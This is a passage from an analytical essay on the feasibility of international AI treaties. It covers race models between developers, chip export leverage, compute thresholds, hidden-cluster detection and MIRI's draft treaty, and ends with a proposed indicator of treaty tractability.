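The example assumes that countries are identical, that no country pays or penalises another, and that the benefit grows steadily with each country that joins. The last assumption suits pollution better than AI. If one forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe, restraint by five countries out of 50 might achieve nothing.

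Suppose instead that each country gets a benefit of 10, but only if all of them restrain themselves, at the same cost of 4.5. No country can free-ride, because one that leaves loses the whole benefit. The obstacle is doubt about whether the others will comply, since restraint is worthwhile only if a country sees at least a 45% chance that they all will. If each of the others complies with 95% probability, independently, that chance is 95% in a group of two but only 38% in a group of 20.

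Scher and colleagues, who insist that a halt must cover every country, describe something close to this all-or-nothing case. If they are right, good monitoring would help an AI treaty more than a climate treaty, because it reduces doubt directly. But a government that does not believe in the danger would not see the treaty's failure as a loss, so it could refuse to join or demand large concessions.

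Treaties can make each country's decision matter more by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, explain why countries that would like to free-ride still accept such clauses. Even in their model, only some countries join the coalition.

### A race without an agreement

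*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

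A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1 ÷ n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ ÷ (e × n), so

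risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n),

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 0.5, which represents moderate rivalry, and μ = 5, which represents a race that depends mostly on skill.

| Teams | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
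|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 10 | 0% | 17% | 38% |
| 20 | 50% | 55% | 58% |

Extra teams never lower the risk when teams know either no team's capability or every team's. When each team knows only its own, five teams are slightly safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With ten teams, the risk is higher again. The drop at five teams also depends on skill mattering a lot. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk when each team knows only its own capability rises from 33% with two teams to 67% with five.

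Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. By these models, a growing number of developers makes an agreement more valuable as well as harder to reach.

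In the table, the risk is highest when everyone knows everyone's capability, which looks bad for a treaty. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, and cut more corners if they learn that they are close. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward restraint.

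In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continually adjust their speed. Secrecy is harmful in their model because a firm that hides its progress can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. A treaty with regular inspections is closer to this model than to one in which each firm chooses only once.

Having many firms does not necessarily prevent restraint. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies two firms that can each stop development for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and have reason to stop in turn, until the last one prefers to stop as well.

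That chain breaks if one firm would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms with little trust in each other both race until a disaster occurs. They do not extend this result to larger groups, but adding rivals makes it more likely that at least one would never stop.

### Firms and states as parties

The race models treat every team as independent, but firms have to obey governments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers.

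A treaty would require far fewer bargains than the number of developers suggests, because only governments would sign it. The 14 or 15 developers that have probably trained above 10^25 FLOP form up to 105 pairs. All but two of the developers, Mistral and Aramco, are American or Chinese, so a single agreement between the United States and China could cover the rest. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race with those two countries as the primary actors.

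A two-party agreement can work only if each government is able and willing to control its firms. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge argues that this is practical because frontier training needs so much hardware that governments can focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Governments could require notice of each large run, later require approval, and deny chips to companies that refuse.

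Governments had done little of this by mid-2026. Ferguson wrote in June that neither race was meaningfully regulated, and that the US government had resisted state initiatives and left the matter to Congress. Oye observes that arms suppliers tend to resist cancelling weapons, even when the cancellation responds to a rival's move. AI companies could resist a treaty in the same way, and a country with more of them may face more lobbying.

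Even two parties may fail to agree if they are rivals. Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Belfield expects an international AI agency to start with American allies and leave China out, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. These obstacles would be just as large if each country had only one AI company.

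### A third state with enough compute

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and a third state acquires 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for ten runs of that size at once. Negotiators now have three relationships to manage instead of one, which is still workable. Enforcement changes more, because if the third state breaks the limit, the United States cannot retaliate by resuming its own training without breaking its promise to China. The United States and China would need a penalty that falls on the third state alone, such as cutting off its chips, and would have to agree on when to use it. The third state could try to divide them, for example by offering one of them cheap electricity for its data centres.

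The third state's bargaining power depends on where its chips come from. Mistral's planned French data centre uses Nvidia chips, so Washington would have leverage over France before talks began. A state that could make its own advanced chips would be in a much stronger position. CNAS thinks no sovereign AI project outside China is likely to do without American technology, which suggests that no third state is in that position yet.

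### Binding others through chip supply

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would formalize this leverage. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with an international agency's safeguards. He takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

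Belfield thinks that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take an active part, because the chip supply chain is so concentrated. They would start by giving each chip an identity number and recording every transfer, with reports from as few as six companies. They would then introduce random audits, and later security features in the chips themselves, such as one that checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the final phase.

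The scheme discourages free-riding by giving members access to chips that outsiders cannot get. In the first coalition example, a country that leaves a large coalition saves 4.5 by ending its restraint and loses the benefit of 1 that its restraint gave it, a net gain of 3.5. If access to chips is worth more than 3.5 to each member, no member gains by leaving, and the coalition can grow to any size.

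Oye warns, however, that a single supplier can break an embargo by selling what the others withhold. The chip supply chain is less vulnerable to this than most because some steps have only one supplier. The government with authority over that supplier can block the step without relying on anyone else's promise.

Domestic production is a more serious threat. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that independent supply chains were years if not decades away, and that most assessments found relatively little smuggling. Later estimates are more worrying. Based on the figures given earlier, Huawei's expected output for 2026 and the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would together be enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

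Withholding new chips works much less well against a state that only wants to exceed a treaty's fixed limit than against one that wants to compete with the leaders. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, so a state without fresh supplies cannot keep up with the frontier. This assumes that the frontier keeps moving, which a treaty with a fixed limit is meant to prevent. Under such a treaty, the third state's existing 300,000 H100-equivalents would remain sufficient for a forbidden run until they wore out, and better algorithms would make them more useful every year.

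Outsiders may also reject rules made by a few suppliers. Belfield accepts that critics could say the scheme unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not, as they say of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as importers, could resent it. Oye adds that small groups usually harm third parties, who then have a reason to undermine the groups. In the 1930s, for example, Britain responded to exclusive trading zones by seeking preferential access to its empire and undermining other countries' preferential deals.

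Belfield answers that export controls already shut China out, while his agreement would give it a way to regain access. China has less reason to accept that offer if it can buy the chips anyway. The United States has since approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and a supplier that sells chips without requiring safeguards loses leverage it could have used to secure them.

### Rivalry and the opening among a few laboratories

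In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) keeps the number of states fixed at two and varies their relative knowledge, their enmity and how much performance they must give up for safety. Axelrod and Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, which concludes the 1985 collection that Oye introduced, lists the number of players as one of three main influences on cooperation but calls perceptions "often decisive".

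Perceptions matter for AI because analysts disagree about what a rational state would do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best for each whatever the other does. It argues that racing is against a state's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes rivals more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Two or even ten governments might need little more than reassurance about one another if the first view is right, but even two would need strong enforcement if the second is.

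The UN Scientific Advisory Board and Belfield both treat the small number of leading companies as an advantage for governance. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

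In September Amodei publicly called for slowing the frontier. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed him, and more than 1,300 people signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The four executives lead four of the five developers with the most compute in the earlier table, and at the end of 2025 their companies had about 5.1 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

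A pact among so few firms might be quick to arrange, but it could be short-lived. Fudenberg and Koh describe a cooperative outcome in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so if American firms paused alone, they might need Chinese developers to join them within a year.

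There is also little evidence that voluntary restraint lasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but evidence that these work in the long term is limited. A company that delays a model for more testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Smaller developers would have reason to share that suspicion. By the earlier estimate, 10 to 20 organisations can already train at 10^26 FLOP, more than the four whose leaders backed the call.

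## The numbers proposed as tipping points

Each extra firm, state or chip makes a treaty harder to agree on and monitor, but the treaty need not fail at any particular number. A *tipping point* is a level beyond which a treaty of a given design stops working. Suppose an agency can review 200 training runs a year. Its staff can handle a rise from 150 applications a year to 190, but at 250 the backlog grows by 50 every year. The agency's tipping point is 200, and hiring would raise it. Most of the effects in the last two sections are more gradual. For example, the detection rate that inspectors need rises smoothly as actors are added, with no level at which monitoring suddenly fails.

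Analysts have suggested four kinds of tipping point. There may be too many models to review. Clusters too small to find may become able to train a dangerous model. A state outside the treaty may become able to train one alone. Too many chips may already be scattered for anyone to register them.

### Too many models to review

Epoch AI warns that a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP could become difficult to operate after a few years, because its median forecast is that more than 200 models will exceed that threshold by 2030. Regulators would have to handle the larger workload or raise the threshold. Epoch AI does not say how many models would be too many. Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to cover 10 to 20 models, and the drafters of the EU's code assumed 5 to 15 providers. Those figures describe a comfortable workload for one regulator, but neither comes from measuring how many reviews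 an office can complete.

A treaty that bans the largest runs creates a different workload, because officials review only the runs it permits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would review permitted runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's search for large models does not go below 10^23 FLOP and misses experiments that developers never release, so its database cannot show how many reviews the draft would require.

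The effect of overloading the agency depends on how the treaty is drafted. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that MIRI published, let a run go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. In the current version, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing. An overloaded agency might have let runs go ahead without review under the earlier rule, whereas under the current one developers would have to wait. The delay would be expensive for them, but it would not produce a dangerous model, and governments could shorten it by paying for more staff.

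### Training on clusters too small to find

For clusters, Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Any group of chips with more than that, whether in one place or networked together, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that limiting computing capacity alone was not enough and proposed counting memory too, as the current text does.

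Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit of 16 would affect few hobbyists, but it is low enough to make a forbidden run very slow. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of training times on clusters of different sizes. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, so the times are shorter than the earlier chip counts imply.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster | Expected registration |
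|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Probably challenging | Year 2 |

By these estimates, a cheater could break the 10^24 limit in about four months with a cluster that inspectors might miss. Scher and colleagues can accept some of this risk because they set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. The tipping point comes when a cluster that inspectors cannot find can train a dangerous model.

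The time left can be estimated from two guesses. Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and that the largest cluster anyone can hide has 1,000. The requirement then has to fall 29-fold. If it falls threefold a year, that takes

log(29) ÷ log(3) ≈ 3.1 years,

and if it falls sixfold a year, 1.9 years. If cheaters can hide only 100 chips, the times are 5.2 and 3.2 years.

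The dates are very uncertain. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and if the true figure is ten times higher or lower than assumed, the date moves by about two years at the threefold rate. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at once. Another jump of that size would reduce the 3.1 years to 1.3.

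### A state that can train alone

Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must cover every country, which implies a tipping point of one outside state. They do not say how many firms or states would make an agreement impossible. They do require at least two members, the United States and China, because they think no agreement is viable without both. Other analysts give only loose phrases, such as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's "smaller number of players" or Barnett's few non-complying states.

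A treaty's limit determines whether one outsider is enough to break it. To reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a state would need about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which France may have if Mistral's planned data centre opened on schedule. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 117 chips, which would have cost under $4 million in 2025. Nearly any government could afford that, so a ban that strict cannot depend on outsiders being unable to train.

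The draft relies on incentives and force instead. Members could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would normally be refused them. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a state that was trying to build superintelligence. Such threats are much less credible against a nuclear-armed state than against a small importer of chips, so which states stay outside matters more than how many do.

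### Too many scattered chips

Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so they reject registering only new ones. They estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, but they do not say how many scattered chips would make registration fail.

Registration has failed if it misses enough chips for a forbidden training run and somebody can use them together. At a treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP, such a run would take roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the world's 30 million. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips is more than three times that number.

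Inspectors could still recover many of these chips, because those in large data centres are fairly easy to find. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register most of the world's chips quickly, since a few large facilities hold most of them. But they base this on the sizes of known AI supercomputers, which are weak evidence about hidden ones. The draft is also inconsistent, because its main text requires governments to register every cluster above the limit within 120 days, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest.

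A treaty could become workable even if too many chips were unaccounted for at the start. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the unaccounted stock would shrink if governments tracked all new production.

### Research rules and falling thresholds

If algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on cluster size protects less every year. Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate and conclude that the smallest cluster inspectors must monitor would shrink to a third of its size each year. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would have to fall below a single chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

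The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. An international technical body would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

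Governments would enforce these rules by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. They base the smaller figure on common opinion and one executive's remark that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. Monitoring all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences would be much more intrusive.

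The draft also sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. Governments cannot recall the ones that people have downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much. The cluster limit does little to enforce this rule, because 16 unregistered H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

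To keep the limits up to date, the technical body would test models trained under the agreement to see how capable a given amount of compute now makes them. If the results were alarming, its director could lower a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto it in the council.

This procedure would get slower if the council grew and every member had a veto. If each member independently had a 90% chance of approving a necessary cut, a council of two would approve it unanimously 81% of the time, a council of five 59%, and a council of ten 35%. MIRI's earlier draft had a council of 15 that decided by majority. Under the same assumption, that council would almost certainly approve the cut, but the United States or China might refuse to join a body that could outvote it.

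### Sixteen chips or eight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest a stricter limit of about eight unmonitored H100s in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not try to calculate where the danger begins. They favor a low limit because setting it too high could lead to everyone's death, while setting it too low would keep a few people from working on interesting projects. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few individuals.

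According to a note in the earlier treaty draft, 16 chips is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time. The current draft allows for a later cut to eight.

Halving the limit would double the time an unregistered cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP, from two years to four. At the threefold rate, better algorithms would cancel that gain in less than eight months. The choice between a limit of eight and one of 16 therefore matters much less than whether the research restrictions work. Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention that a very low limit would require inspectors to find more clusters, and that smaller clusters are harder to find.

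### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks.

The strength of this argument depends on the 10% figure, which comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably prefer a less burdensome plan.

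Another objection is that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards, but do not work these out in detail. The draft also gives inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This makes the draft easier for governments to accept but weakens checks in some of the places where a state could best hide a project.

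Enforcement is the hardest problem. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a government that openly broke the agreement could start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might delay that training by a decade or more. They would rather preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would stop a violator in time, though they admit success is hard to predict.

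The inspection rules give some reason for doubt. A challenge inspection, which lets inspectors enter a site where they suspect a violation, would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Each country would also gather its own intelligence, which would help, but satellites and informants cannot always replace a visit. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, unless the council changes the number.

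### The case against any tipping point

*Keep the Future Human*, a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower a treaty's compute limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if that became safe. Lowering the limit postpones the tipping point, but the earlier calculation shows that a limit falling threefold a year would soon reach equipment that nobody could reasonably monitor.

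Governments can also expand monitoring. MIRI expects them to widen the definition of AI compute eventually, although most ordinary processors are too weak to matter yet. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could order a country to move its chips into fewer facilities, so the number of sites is partly a policy choice. Permanent inspectors already have a precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every US commercial nuclear power plant.

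Remote monitoring would help most with many sites, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions may take another two to five years to develop. At the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, the cluster limit would have to fall below one H100 after about two and a half years, near the short end of that range. Expanded monitoring may therefore arrive too late unless that progress slows.

Some treaties have worked without full coverage. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived India, Pakistan and Israel acquiring weapons outside it, and North Korea leaving it to do the same. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, and later agreements limited those too. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence is different because a single one could be as destructive as a large nuclear war. If they are right, the nuclear record is weak evidence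 that an AI treaty could tolerate gaps. But a treaty could survive several early violations and tighten its rules afterwards if those violations would cause only limited harm.

A crisis could also make states accept terms they now refuse. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger. They propose that states start with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of large training runs. States do sometimes give up weapons they already have, as naval powers did when they agreed in 1922 to scrap dozens of large warships. But a scare over AI might not lead to restraint, because a frightened government might speed up its own AI development instead.

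This argument applies better to political obstacles than to technical ones. A crisis can change a government's position in days, but it cannot make a published algorithm secret again or reveal where scattered chips have gone.

### Turning the counts into an indicator

An indicator of tractability should begin with a specific treaty limit, because the same stock of chips can be harmless under one limit and enough for hundreds of violations under another. The next step is to calculate a margin:

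margin = chips needed for a forbidden run ÷ chips available to a potential violator.

A margin above 1 means that the violator lacks the hardware. Below 1, the treaty has to rely on detection, penalties or persuasion. At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s has a margin of 29. A country with 35,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of Mistral's planned site, has a margin of 0.8. If someone could bring together all the chips smuggled into China, which the median estimate puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents, the margin would be 0.04.

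At a limit of 10^24 FLOP, all these margins are a hundred times lower, so even the hidden cluster falls to 0.3.

| What to track | How often | What should lower the estimate | What should raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States outside the agreement with a margin below 1 | Every six months, and after large chip sales | Another state acquires enough chips | One of these states joins |
| Unregistered chips | Every three months | More chips go missing | Inspectors find missing chips, or the chips wear out |
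| Compute needed for a given capability | Every year, and after any major new method | It falls faster than the treaty can lower its limits | It falls more slowly |
| Smallest cluster inspectors can reliably find | Every year | Inspectors miss larger clusters in trials | Inspectors find smaller ones in trials |
| Permitted runs awaiting review | Every three months | The backlog keeps growing | The backlog shrinks |

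The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, so it needs to be checked often. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have governments update their registers every 90 days, which is often enough. Efficiency estimates, however, are too imprecise for quarterly changes to mean much.

The lowest margin deserves the most weight, since a cheater will look for the easiest route. Averaging would let a high margin for large data centres hide a low one for smuggled chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that developers can pool compute from separate sites, so the margin should also cover all the chips one actor controls.

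Analysts should also ignore changes that are smaller than the error in the data or that come from better searching. If Epoch AI finds ten data centres that opened two years ago, the world has not become harder to monitor. The discovery may even help, because inspectors now know where to go.

A hypothetical treaty between the United States and China allows training above 10^26 FLOP only after a review. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above that threshold will rise from 24 at the end of 2026 to 47 at the end of 2027. In this example, American and Chinese companies train all 23 new models on registered chips, and the number of states that can train at this scale stays at three.

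The model count has nearly doubled, but no new government needs to join and no more chips are unaccounted for. If each review takes one person a year, the agency needs 23 reviewers in 2027, up from 17 in 2026. That is a small cost for two governments, so the estimate of tractability should barely change. It should fall much more if the model count stays at 24 and a fourth state installs 35,000 H100-equivalents outside the treaty.

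The conclusion would change if developers released many of the new models for download. Other people could then improve them with far less compute than it took to train them, sometimes on clusters too small to register. An indicator should therefore count new open-weight models near the frontier separately, and lower the estimate of a treaty's feasibility when their number rises, even if the number of capable states does not.
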